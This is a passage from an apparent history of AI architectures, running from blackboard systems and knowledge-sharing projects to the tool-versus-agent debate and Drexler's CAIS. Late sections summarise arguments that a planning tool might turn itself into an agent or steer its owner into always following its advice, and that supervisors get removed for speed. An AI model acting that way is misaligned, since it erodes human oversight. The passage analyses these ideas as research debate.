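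Carrying out this action wrote an unmanageably large set of possible locations for Helix 2 on the domain blackboard. When BB1 updated its agenda, the size of the set triggered a control knowledge source called Now-Restrict. The blocked yoking action triggered another, Enable-Priority-Action, which detected highly rated actions that were blocked. A standing focus gave control actions precedence, so the scheduler ran these two on cycles 28 and 29. Now-Restrict posted a focus on reducing the number of possible locations for Helix 2, and Enable-Priority-Action posted a focus on anchoring Helix 3.

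The ratings had now changed. On cycle 30 the scheduler chose to anchor Helix 3, and on cycle 31 a control action removed the focus that had favored this step. On cycle 32 PROTEAN reduced the number of locations for Helix 2 by sampling them, and on cycle 33 it removed the focus for that step too. On cycle 34 it returned to its original plan and finally yoked the two helices.

When something BB1 rated highly was blocked, the system generated a goal of removing the obstacle, then dropped the goal once it had succeeded. No programmer had written the instruction "anchor Helix 3 on cycle 30". Of the systems in this line, BB1 has the best claim to pass the third test from the opening section, which is whether a system keeps pursuing a goal when circumstances change.

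Enable-Priority-Action worked backwards only from an action already on the agenda. A companion called Satisfy-Priority-Focus was meant to find ways to make a desired kind of action possible when none was ready to run, but its designers had not yet implemented it in 1987. Everything in the example also served a strategy, "incrementally assemble one partial arrangement", that programmers had written a PROTEAN knowledge source to post on cycle 0. BB1 moved the goal out of the scheduler's code and onto a blackboard, where other knowledge sources, also written by people, could add to it or revise it.

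This planning took time. Eight of PROTEAN's first nine cycles went to control. The other worked on the protein, but it only created an empty arrangement to hold the pieces. Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues report in *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* (1989) that Alan Garvey presented experiments "showing conclusively" that the benefits of control reasoning in PROTEAN outweighed its overhead. Johnson and Hayes-Roth, whose system it was, wrote only that current evidence suggested this. Their caution seems wiser, because the result came from one application.

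### A general framework, or a general system?

By the mid-1980s the blackboard had worked in enough fields to be a serious candidate for a general problem-solving method, though its advocates did not think it suited every problem. Nii and colleagues recommended it for tasks that involved a large volume of data, divided naturally into levels, and had too many possible solutions to feasibly list and prune. Experts also needed at least informal theories for interpreting the data. Nii and colleagues compared solving such problems to assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Many problems fit that description, but some, such as adding up a company's accounts, do not.

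The obvious way to exploit such breadth was to separate the machinery from the application and sell or share the machinery. *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective* (Nii, 1986) distinguishes application systems, which have domain knowledge built in, from "skeletal" systems. The latter, usually called shells, offered a blackboard, a format for knowledge sources and some means of control.

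Two early shells left much of the work to the people building applications with them. AGE, from Stanford, let a builder choose among ready-made control schemes, but the builder still had to say which events mattered most. Hearsay-III, which Erman and others developed at the University of Southern California, put scheduling on a separate blackboard several years before BB1 became well known. The application's programmers had to write the scheduling knowledge sources and the basic scheduler that ran them. At a workshop in August 1980, teams used AGE, Hearsay-III and six other tools on the same problem, tracing a chemical spill at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The AGE team had to write knowledge sources about spills, and nothing from earlier work on sonar or speech helped with that.

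BB1 went furthest in making control knowledge reusable, but a shell could only manage a plan's progress, not supply its content. PROTEAN was built on ACCORD, a layer of general concepts for arrangement problems, which was itself built on BB1. In the opening cycles of the published run, four of the eight control steps came from generic knowledge sources that belonged to BB1 and four from knowledge sources written for PROTEAN. The generic ones started, advanced or closed parts of a plan, while the PROTEAN ones supplied its content: assemble one arrangement, define it, create the space for it, and include all the structures.

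Builders found even the underlying software hard to reuse. Corkill, Gallagher and Johnson, who were developing a shell, called the blackboard "deceptively difficult to implement effectively" for a particular application, and noted that developers had built most blackboard systems from scratch. Participants at the 1987 workshop agreed on the basic parts of a blackboard system but expected the control mechanisms to differ with the application. After more than a decade of work, the field had several good ways to decide which component should act next, but no general method.

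As with Hearsay-II, the finished systems built on the general framework were specialized. PROTEAN could not have located the spill, even though a blackboard suited both that task and its own.

### Decline, survival and the defence

Critics at the 1987 workshop also complained that blackboard systems were slow. Some thought them too slow for real-time work, others thought them fit only for prototypes, and a few thought them too slow to be useful at all. Defenders replied that existing designs were fast enough, and that better databases, better control knowledge and parallel hardware would improve them further. The participants admitted that they had no accepted way to measure performance, which made the argument hard to settle. SIAP supports the defenders, since it had processed real ocean data in real time by 1980.

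Competition did more damage in speech recognition, the blackboard's original field. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie-Mellon, completed Sphinx, which recognised about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on. It used hidden Markov models, probabilistic networks trained on recordings, and so was closer to Dragon and Harpy than to Hearsay-II. Where enough data existed, training replaced much of the rule-writing that Hearsay-II's builders had done. The market for expert systems, which rely on hand-written knowledge, also shrank at the end of the 1980s, and blackboard shells were part of that market.

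The blackboard survived best as a way to connect programs. In CODGER, a system for steering outdoor robots at Carnegie-Mellon, it mainly passed messages and kept the other parts synchronised. In the 1990s, engineers rebuilding the data pipeline for the Hubble Space Telescope turned to a simple blackboard because their old controller needed a destination for every message, and one failed program could disrupt the whole system. A 1991 article in the trade magazine AI Expert stressed the same independence between the parts. These uses kept the loose connections but dropped most of the elaborate control. Research on distributed control became part of the study of multi-agent systems, where Lesser and his students remained influential.

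Supporters of the blackboard could fairly say that its designers had been short of knowledge and computing power, and that neither shortage was a fault in the architecture. The shortage of computing power explains some slow programs, but a faster computer would only have let PROTEAN examine more arrangements of helices. The shortage of knowledge is a stronger defence. Glenn Abrett and Mark Burstein, in a paper in Baumann's *Expert Systems Workshop* (1986), complained that developers usually started each new expert system with an empty knowledge base, even though every system needed some general knowledge about the world. The knowledge developers did enter was too sketchy to help much.

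Anyone who accepts this defence gives up the claim that connection produces general ability. If blackboard systems stayed narrow because they lacked knowledge, their breadth depended on what people put into them, and connecting the parts did not supply what was missing. Abrett and Burstein's remedy was to carry general knowledge over from one system to the next, so that it would become more detailed and precise over time. They expected this to make most expert systems far more capable and robust, provided that one system could use knowledge written for another.

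## Sharing knowledge between separately built systems, 1984–2007

In *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing*, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) proposed a way for AI systems to use one another's knowledge. Like Abrett and Burstein, they objected to building each system from scratch, which they blamed for keeping most systems small or medium-sized. They wanted developers to start from a library, where they would choose ontologies (formal vocabularies that fix what the terms in a knowledge base mean), add ready-made reasoning programs, and write only the knowledge that was new. The finished system could also send questions to other systems and rely on their reasoning.

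The group promised bigger, cheaper and more robust systems, but did not claim that a mind would emerge from them. Its plan is still a good test of whether connecting specialised systems produces general ability, because the group aimed to give them a common language, a way to call on each other and a large stock of parts.

### Cyc, the rival plan

Cyc put all its knowledge in one store. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, because he thought expert systems failed so easily for lack of common sense. For instance, a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters is no help in an evacuation if it has no information about evacuations. In 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had worked on HASP, argued that an intelligent system often has to fall back on more general knowledge, or on analogies from distant subjects. Lenat's staff began writing this general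 knowledge by hand.

By 1998 Cyc held just under a million axioms relating about 50,000 terms. Fewer than 2 percent were facts of the kind found in an almanac. Most recorded things people rarely need to say, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, or that you can't use a tool unless you are where it is.

Neches and colleagues considered the two plans compatible. Cyc could be one very large item in their library, and translators could move knowledge into and out of it. But their plan didn't require developers to accept a single representation or broad account of the world. Specialists could write small ontologies for their own subjects, and these might gradually merge. Cyc's builders divided it into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, because statements that make sense in one context can contradict those in another. They therefore also had to reconcile different views,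 though in their case one organisation could settle the disputes.

### Four obstacles to sharing

DARPA, the US Air Force's research office and two other bodies funded the researchers' project, the Knowledge Sharing Effort. The researchers identified four obstacles and set up a working group for each.

One obstacle was that knowledge bases used different languages. The group expected this to continue because no language suited every problem. It therefore designed an intermediate language called the Knowledge Interchange Format, or KIF. KIF was an extended form of predicate logic, a notation for statements about objects and their relations. For example, it could define a bachelor as a man who is not married. Translating directly between every pair of ten languages would take ninety one-way translators, but translating through KIF would take only twenty.

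Translating into KIF turned out to be much easier than translating out of it. In *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort*, Patil, Fikes and colleagues explained that KIF can express the same proposition in many equivalent forms, but the receiving program recognises only some of them. For example, a program might accept "no bachelor is married" but not the equivalent "nobody who is married is a bachelor". The researchers called the general problem intractable and hoped that imperfect translators would usually be good enough with a person helping. Several years later, in *Large-Scale Repositories of Highly Expressive Reusable Knowledge*, Fikes and Farquhar (1997) still described translators as difficult to build and maintain because experts had to code them by hand.

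A second group worked on dialects, the small differences between languages of the same family. It tried to agree on a core that every language in a family would support. The group mostly debated what that core should contain and which conclusions every system had to be able to draw.

Systems had no standard way to query each other, so researchers developed the message language KQML. The remaining obstacle, which proved the hardest, was that knowledge bases categorized the world differently. Neches and colleagues imagine one knowledge base that divides objects into physical and abstract, and another that divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and things without consciousness. Neither scheme is wrong, but a program can't combine them unless somebody works out how their categories relate.

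In 1990 a summer project at Stanford found that several groups had modelled mechanical devices with the same basic ideas, such as module, port and connection, but in slightly different terms and notation. A shared ontology could resolve those differences. When researchers met the following March, however, some thought it was too early to standardise any ontology, and the participants settled on small experiments between groups that wanted to share.

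Stanford's Ontolingua system gave such groups a library of ontologies and a website where they could combine existing ontologies into new ones. Fikes and Farquhar expected small groups of experts to write the parts of a large ontology for military command, a board of editors to merge the parts and check them for consistency, and a larger group of reviewers to comment. Much of this work was getting people to agree, which software could only help organise.

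### One KQML message

The designers of KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, wanted it to become a standard language for knowledge bases, as SQL is for databases. A KQML message has three layers. The innermost holds the content, in KIF or another language. The middle layer gives the type of message, such as a question or an assertion, along with the language and ontology of the content. The outer layer gives the sender, the recipient and an identifying number.

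Patil and colleagues give an example from a project on planning military transport, in which a program asks where an airport is:

`(ask (geoloc lax (?long ?lat)) :number-answers 1 :ontology drpi-geo)`

The content, in the inner brackets, is a statement about the location of `lax`, Los Angeles airport, with blanks for the longitude and latitude. The message uses `ask` to make this a question, requests one answer, and takes its terms from an ontology called `drpi-geo`. Suppose a planning program sends this message but has no information about which other program can answer. A "facilitator", an agent that routes messages, can forward it to a program that has registered as a source of geographical data. That program searches its store for a statement that fits the pattern, fills in the blanks and replies.

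Suppose the reply is –118.4 and 33.9. These numbers are right if both programs count degrees east of Greenwich as positive. If the planner counts west as positive, it will place the airport in eastern China. The `drpi-geo` ontology is supposed to prevent this by fixing the convention, but KQML doesn't interpret the content, so it can't check whether either program follows the ontology named in the message. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language and a message protocol are not enough for sharing content.

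The message also doesn't include the planner's reason for sending it or the other program's reason for answering. KQML's designers defined its message types by assuming that every agent already has a store of information, which they compared to beliefs, and a store of goals that may affect its later behaviour. Messages can change both stores. For example, a `monitor` message gives the recipient the goal of telling the sender whenever a certain kind of statement becomes true.

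KQML therefore let one program pass a goal to another, as the nodes of Lesser and Corkill's vehicle-tracking testbed had done. But it didn't specify where the first goal came from, which in practice was a user or a programmer. Adding a goal to a program's store also didn't give the program any new ability to achieve it. "Agent" in KQML meant any program that could handle the messages, including one that would count as a tool in this report.

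The early trials were small. In Designworld, a system for making prototype circuits, eighteen programs on six machines exchanged messages in KIF and a language similar to KQML. Together they designed a circuit, had a robot assemble it and, if necessary, diagnosed and repaired faults. In another trial, research groups in Palo Alto connected four existing engineering systems, each modelling part of a small robotic arm. The programs did together what none could do alone, so they pass the easiest of the four tests. But people had chosen the programs to fit the job, and Patil and colleagues say the experiments had not yet made severe demands on KIF.

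### The High-Performance Knowledge Bases project

DARPA tested these ideas on a larger scale in the High-Performance Knowledge Bases project, a three-year programme that ended in 1999 and cost $34 million. The project aimed to build knowledge bases of around a million axioms quickly, largely from reusable parts.

Two companies led teams that put the parts together. Teknowledge built its system around Cyc. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) connected separate programs and knowledge bases from Stanford, SRI International and others through a common interface. When SRI's theorem prover needed a fact about a country, it retrieved it from a separate knowledge base made from the CIA's *World Factbook*, much as a language model now calls an outside program. The members of SAIC's team also shared an "upper ontology" of about 3,000 very general terms, most of them from Cyc. The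 programme thus came close to comparing Lenat's plan with that of the Knowledge Sharing Effort.

The main task was to help analysts during an international crisis. In the fictional scenario, fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The systems had to answer questions such as what risks Iran would face by closing it. Both teams had the question templates in advance, but the templates could generate billions of questions, too many to prepare for one by one.

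*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), the final report on SRI's part of the work, describes the first evaluation, in June 1998. Each team's system was given 110 new questions. The team then had four days to improve the system before it tried the same questions again, followed by a similar batch it had not seen. The organisers next changed the scenario and repeated the cycle. Experts marked more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving each up to three points for correctness and separate marks for its explanation, sources and formal version of the question.

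Both systems improved after the four days, and both did about as well on similar new questions as on the old ones, so the teams had added more than answers to the old questions. Teknowledge's system answered more questions and got more of them right in every round. Counting only the questions each system answered, the two were about equal at first, with full marks for correctness on 60 to 70 percent. After the scenario changed, Teknowledge's system led by about ten percentage points.

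That lead is some evidence for Lenat's view that general knowledge helps most when circumstances change, but it isn't conclusive, because Cyc had a thirteen-year head start on SAIC's newly assembled collection. Despite Cyc's size, Teknowledge and Cycorp, the company that by then ran Cyc, still had to add some 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions for the first year's test alone.

A second task was to predict how an enemy would repair or get around a bombed bridge or tunnel. For this, Teknowledge's engineers reused knowledge already in Cyc. They wrote a single rule, that you must have control of something to use it as a device. This covered using an armoured vehicle to clear rubble, a mine plough to cross a minefield and a bulldozer to cut into a riverbank, because Cyc already classed all three as the same general kind of event.

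Planners from the University of Southern California and George Mason University still did better overall than Teknowledge's at this task, and the evaluators judged that both performed at an expert level. The Southern California group, the only one to attempt every problem, warned that each extension made the next one harder. After adding knowledge about clearing mines, for example, a planner's builders had to reconsider its knowledge about fording rivers. If that is typical, the work of building a knowledge base grows faster than its coverage.

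The third task showed that the project's programs were far from easy to combine. Several were supposed to work together to find convoys and military sites from the movements of more than 9,000 simulated vehicles, but the teams ran out of time to integrate them fully. Working separately, three of the programs detected between 64 and 85 percent of the convoys, but none was good at identifying the type of site it had found. The simulated data may have contained too few clues, so these results are weak evidence of what an integrated system would have achieved.

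### The work of reusing knowledge

In *Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied the project's first year and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. They measured the rate of reuse as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of terms a task needs and *k* is the number of those terms that already exist in an earlier knowledge base.

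SRI applied this measure to the crisis knowledge base it had finished by the end of the second year. The upper ontology supplied 16 percent of the names for classes, relations, functions and individuals. SRI's first-year knowledge base supplied 21 percent, and the version from just before the final test supplied 62 percent. Of the axioms the system used to answer questions, 8 percent came from the upper ontology and 71 percent from the version just before the test.

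SRI's engineers reused a lot of their own recent work and much less of what others had written for general use. They point out that the 16 percent is still valuable, because nobody had designed the upper ontology for this application. The ontology supplied every term they needed for time, which works the same way in a war as in a factory, and for paths, such as a pipeline from one place to another. But it contained no if-then rules, so it gave SRI a vocabulary and a classification, and the engineers had to find the reasoning elsewhere.

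Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000), in *Using Prior Knowledge*, describe the labour involved in five steps.

*Translation* was the easiest part and took a small fraction of the development time. The upper ontology was in Cycorp's own language, so SRI and Stanford wrote a program to convert it. They had to establish, for instance, that Cycorp's relation "genls" meant the same as "subclass-of" in their system.

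*Comprehension* came next, because engineers had to understand how an ontology was organised before they could use it. SRI's staff relied on Cycorp's documentation and a graphical browser, which they used throughout the project to find existing concepts and decide where new ones belonged.

*Slicing* meant taking only the part they needed. An engineer listed the terms the application needed, and a program added the more general classes above them and any classes that restricted how the terms could be used. The upper ontology had 16,434 axioms, and SRI's final slice had 2,544. The team argued in its final report that seeking agreement on the rest would have wasted effort.

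*Reformulation* changed how knowledge was expressed to suit a different reasoning program. In Cyc, "mother" was a relation between two people. SRI turned it into a function, which guarantees that everyone has exactly one mother and lets the theorem prover substitute one name for another. The engineers could automate this because they were converting only simple statements, and they admitted that the practical benefit was unclear.

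*Merging* required people to talk to each other. SRI and a Stanford laboratory had both represented situations in which one party supports another's action, such as a terrorist attack. One way is to define "supporting a terrorist attack" as a type of event, and another is to give every action a "supports" property whose value can be a terrorist attack. Both are sensible, but a question written for one design will miss information stored in the other. The two groups met and chose the property.

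SRI's final report gives an optimistic view of this last step. It argues that researchers had put too much emphasis on agreeing what terms mean, and that merging would stop being a bottleneck if every project started from the same well-designed core. This seems only to shift the difficulty to the core, which people would still have to agree on and then keep to. The report also acknowledges that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's.

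Even a successful translation into formal terms could change a question. One test question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. SRI's engineers mapped "launch" to "attack", which came under an existing class of hostile social actions, and added a class for ballistic missiles. The formal question became whether Iran had attacked with a ballistic missile after the Shah's reign. It had no separate condition for wartime, and would have excluded a test firing during a war. An analyst might well have meant an attack, but a person had to decide that before the system could start.

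### Project Halo and the price of a textbook

Project Halo tested how well such systems could learn a school subject if experts wrote it down for them. Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, chose 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook and hired three teams to encode them. The subject required long chains of reasoning but little knowledge of everyday life. After four months, Vulcan cut off the teams' access to the systems and released an exam of 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American pupils take for college credit. Three chemistry professors marked the answers.

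*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes how a system built by SRI and its partners answered a question about what happens when solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide are mixed. Both are ionic compounds, so the system classified the reaction as one in which they exchange ions, producing nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. It then applied a rule from the textbook's solubility table, that nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water, and concluded that this compound would form a solid. Nobody had written a rule for this particular mixture, so the system had to combine separately written chemical laws, which is a real if limited kind of generality.

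| Team | Correct answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI and partners | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues estimate that 49 percent was equivalent to a 3 on the Advanced Placement scale of 1 to 5, enough for credit at some good universities. The comparison is rough because the exam covered only part of the syllabus and engineers had two weeks to translate the questions into each system's formal language, help that pupils don't need. SRI's system also scored higher on multiple-choice questions (70 percent) than on free-form ones (35 percent).

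The free-form questions showed how rigid the systems were. One was about the difference between the two 3s in "3HNO₃", where the first is the number of molecules and the second is the number of oxygen atoms in each. All three systems had information about this difference, but none had a method for comparing the two concepts and explaining how they differed.

SRI's team spent about 28 person-months encoding the 70 pages: four on the basic design, six on having chemists summarise the material, fifteen on writing it in formal language and three on making the explanations readable. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would take one person more than thirty years. The three teams' work cost roughly $10,000 a page. Barker and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 percent of their finished knowledge base came from an existing library of general concepts, such as unit conversion, and that the rest was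 new.

Some of the knowledge was also wrong, because the engineers who wrote the formal statements were not chemists. For example, they asserted that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids, which is false. Barker and colleagues concluded that chemists should enter the knowledge themselves, but the tools were not yet good enough.

Cycorp's result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that general knowledge would make each new subject easier to add. Cycorp came last, behind a company that had started from nothing, although its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either rival's. Its engineers could not show any measurable benefit from the additional knowledge. Cyc lost some marks because it sometimes gave several letters as its answer to a multiple-choice question, which earned nothing, and because its explanations could run to more than sixteen pages. It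 did slightly better than the others at giving correct answers in the section of detailed calculations. Common sense is also probably of little use in solving chemical equations. But Lenat had bet that a broad foundation would help with subjects his staff had not prepared for, and in chemistry it seems to have helped very little.

### The Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted to extend knowledge sharing to the whole web. *The Semantic Web*, a 2001 Scientific American article he wrote with James Hendler and Ora Lassila, proposed that websites publish data in a formal language, with links to ontologies that define the terms, so that software agents could act on the data for people. In the article's opening example, Lucy's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the treatment details from the doctor's agent, searches for well-rated clinics near her mother's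 home that the insurance covers, and tries to match their free appointments with Lucy's and her brother's schedules. When her brother objects to driving in rush hour, he has his own agent search again with stricter conditions. These would have been agents in the full sense if they could find another way when a plan failed, though their goals would still have come from Lucy and her brother.

In 2007 Hendler published an editorial in IEEE Intelligent Systems titled *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* By then the web's standards body had approved RDF, a common data format, and OWL, a language for ontologies. Organisations were using both, mainly to combine and search data, so it was hard to blame the lack of agents on missing standards. Incentives may have been a larger problem. A clinic had little reason to publish its open appointments in a formal vocabulary when there were no agents to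 read them, and a company had little reason to build an agent when so few clinics published theirs. Publishing also cost money, and the terms in each clinic's data had to match those used by insurers and doctors.

### Why connection was not enough

The technical connections in these projects usually worked. KQML messages reached the right programs, and SAIC could add new components without major changes if they followed the common interface. But the interface did not provide the knowledge itself or agreement on what the terms meant. People had to supply both by hand, and each new subject required more of this work. Adding another program to such a network gave the others access to its answers, but only on subjects someone had already encoded and in terms someone had already matched.

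Supporters could reply that the projects were too small or too short for reuse to save more work than it required. SRI's figures give this some support, since a team that kept working on one subject reused most of what it had. Cyc is the better test of scale. It had an advantage on broad political questions but no visible one in chemistry. This fits the modest claim that general knowledge helps with general questions, but not the stronger expectation that a large enough collection becomes capable in subjects nobody has entered into it.

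The evidence about agency is much thinner. None of these evaluations found a system pursuing a goal that nobody had given it, but they were very unlikely to find one. The crisis and chemistry systems answered questions and did nothing in between, so they were tools, however much they knew. No examiner blocked a system's usual route to a goal to see whether it would find another. The absence of unplanned goals therefore shows only that connecting question-answering programs did not obviously produce any. It is weak evidence about networks whose components already act on goals of their own.

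Nearly all of the components were also hand-written, and their builders had to repair every gap. One exception was Disciple, the George Mason planner from the bridge-repair task. A military engineer or other expert showed it examples of how to break a repair job into steps and helped it find the reasons for each step. Disciple then worked out general rules from these examples and reasons. In two weeks its knowledge base grew by about 70 percent, and the share of problems it attempted rose from 47.5 to 80 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. It still needed a human teacher and an ontology that people had prepared, and it learned only one task. But it made faster progress in reducing the work of encoding knowledge than the hand-built systems had, which is a reason not to assume that their limits apply to components that learn.

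## The debate over tools, services and agents, 2008–2022

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a single system, built by a small team with a few deep insights, might improve its own design so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected competence at many tasks to need many separate innovations and a lot of knowledge, more than one firm could produce. He thought firms would specialise and their AI systems would advance together by trading modules and content. He admired Cyc for similar reasons and defended it during the exchange in a post called *I Heart CYC*.

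Yudkowsky objected in *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* that this kind of trade is hard, since nobody writing a chess program could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Even two AIs with the same design would have trouble if each had formed its own concept of an apple, because whatever they then learned about apples would in effect be in two different languages. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in incompatible varieties and then settle on standards, because anyone who adopts the common standard can use what everybody else makes.

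The knowledge-sharing projects of the 1990s support Yudkowsky's view that sharing knowledge between systems is difficult, since even groups on the same DARPA team had to meet to reconcile their terms. They don't refute Hanson, because he was predicting what a mature industry would do. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using one neural network and a search procedure, and became stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could work without parts from outside suppliers. Hanson answered that success at one game is weak evidence about systems that must do many different things.

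Hanson's trading economy would be more capable than any of its members, but he did not suggest it would acquire a goal of its own. The later debate was mostly about goals.

### AI that only advises

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had helped found. He complained that the institute neglected the difference between an agent and what he called a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues against Karnofsky's proposal but quotes it at length.

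Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He said tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, along with the likely results and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all modern software, and so could build even an AI with general ability as a tool.

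Yudkowsky answered the next month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A driver can judge a suggested route because it is short and the driver already knows what matters about it. A plan for curing a disease would have far more consequences than anyone could read, so the program would have to select which ones to report. Selecting well takes a good model of what people care about, and building that model is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

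This reply is convincing that a tool can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a tool becomes an agent. Someone who follows bad advice can do great harm even if the adviser has no goal.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes the stronger claim that, for almost any goal a tool is asked to plan for, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The tool is itself one of the available resources, and it may be cleverer than anything else its owner has. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or arrange for the owner to consult the tool often and always take its advice.

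In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a tool with a finite instruction, such as to make a million paperclips and stop, would have no use for an agent that never stopped. The reply was that a tool instructed to suggest one plan and stop could still suggest a plan that used such an agent. Another reader thought it was pointless to speculate about how undefined systems might fail. Armstrong said he could construct a toy case in which the argument held, but that working out how far it extended to real systems would be a much longer project.

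The argument depends on what the tool can include in a plan. Google Maps searches over roads, so it cannot recommend changes to its own software, however good it gets at finding routes. A planner that can consider any action could recommend such changes, but someone would still have to carry out the plan, and a wary owner could refuse.

### The pressure to let AI act

Gwern's essay gives an economic reason why owners might not refuse, based on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading program whose human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision can therefore never run more than twice as fast as it does now, but a rival that removes the supervisor doesn't have this limit.

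People also end up contributing little as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern reports, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

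The essay's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking, because a program learns more from data it chooses. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If the labelled points are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the change to within a fraction ε of the line. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one part in a thousand, it needs about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

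Gwern finds similar gains at every level, from networks that choose which part of an image to examine to programs that design other networks. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing.

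"Action" is a broad term in this second argument. A network that chooses where to look in an image is making a decision, as Hearsay-II's scheduler did at every step, but such decisions don't amount to pursuing a goal in the outside world. The economic argument is stronger because it concerns actions that affect other people, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Spreadsheets and word processors responded to users' instructions throughout this period, and customers did not abandon them for versions that acted unprompted.

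### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, agreed that people would want AI systems that plan and act, but denied that they would need a single general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of specialised services that together can do any task, including developing new services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a sympathetic but sceptical response, notes a parallel with Drexler's earlier work, which favoured atomically precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

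Drexler expects the collection of services to have general ability that no single service has, but he sees no reason why this should make the collection an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI", and that he had avoided the term "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent. In his account, agents are among the products that the services can make.

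The argument rests on four premises, and his critics do not all attack the same one.

### Can work be split into bounded services?

In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a widely read summary of Drexler's 210-page report, Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a particular job within set limits on its output, resources and time. He gives the example of a superhuman translator, which might need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, but whose job is still to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler bases his case for splitting larger jobs into services on software engineering, where programmers build complex services from simpler ones with defined interfaces.

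Ngo doubts that difficult intellectual work divides so neatly into separate services. To write his response, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an advanced AI may have modules, but thinks a system that learns its own internal structure will outcompete one whose parts people can specify and understand. He also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, and argues that if many services needed the same faculties, merging them would be more efficient.

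The history of blackboard systems gives Ngo some support. Hearsay-II's parser, for example, worked far better once it stored its partial results internally instead of on the shared blackboard. Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge but a narrow job, as the translator does. This answers the worry about shared knowledge better than the worry about speed, because it doesn't show that services with separate jobs can exchange knowledge quickly enough.

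Language models then changed the debate. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts much of the report but argues that it neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many uses. The report had led him to expect developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler conceded that year that he had envisaged specialised systems, and that a single model could now provide many services. He added, correctly, that general models are easy to adapt to particular roles. His reply preserves the idea of bounded jobs but gives up the idea that general ability must come from combining narrow components, since a single model already has much of that ability.

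### Can services cover every task?

A fixed list of services could not handle a task that was not on it, so Drexler proposes a service that develops new services. Given a new task, it would interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, and improve it after users had tried it. Shah adds that it might train a new system or combine existing services. Drexler regards this open-ended capacity as general intelligence, and he expects a pool of cooperating development services to provide it.

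Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. The conclusion follows, but the first premise assumes most of what a sceptic would question. Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

Older systems such as blackboards and shared knowledge bases stayed narrow because people had to write new components before the systems could cover a new subject. Drexler proposes to automate that work. If that works, the general ability would come mostly from the services that develop new services, and much less from the connections among all the others. It would also be a planned result, because somebody would have set out to build those development services.

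Ngo objects that services would be slow to take on new tasks. Humans learn new tasks quickly, and a system that could do the same would not have to wait for another service to retrain it. He thinks such a system would be more efficient than a service and would be the sort of AGI people already worry about. Drexler prefers to separate learning from performance. A development service can learn from the combined experience of a million self-driving cars, then send each car a fixed program that learns nothing on the road. This approach suits driving, where the same task recurs constantly, better than a job that nobody has done before.

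### Does any service need an open-ended goal?

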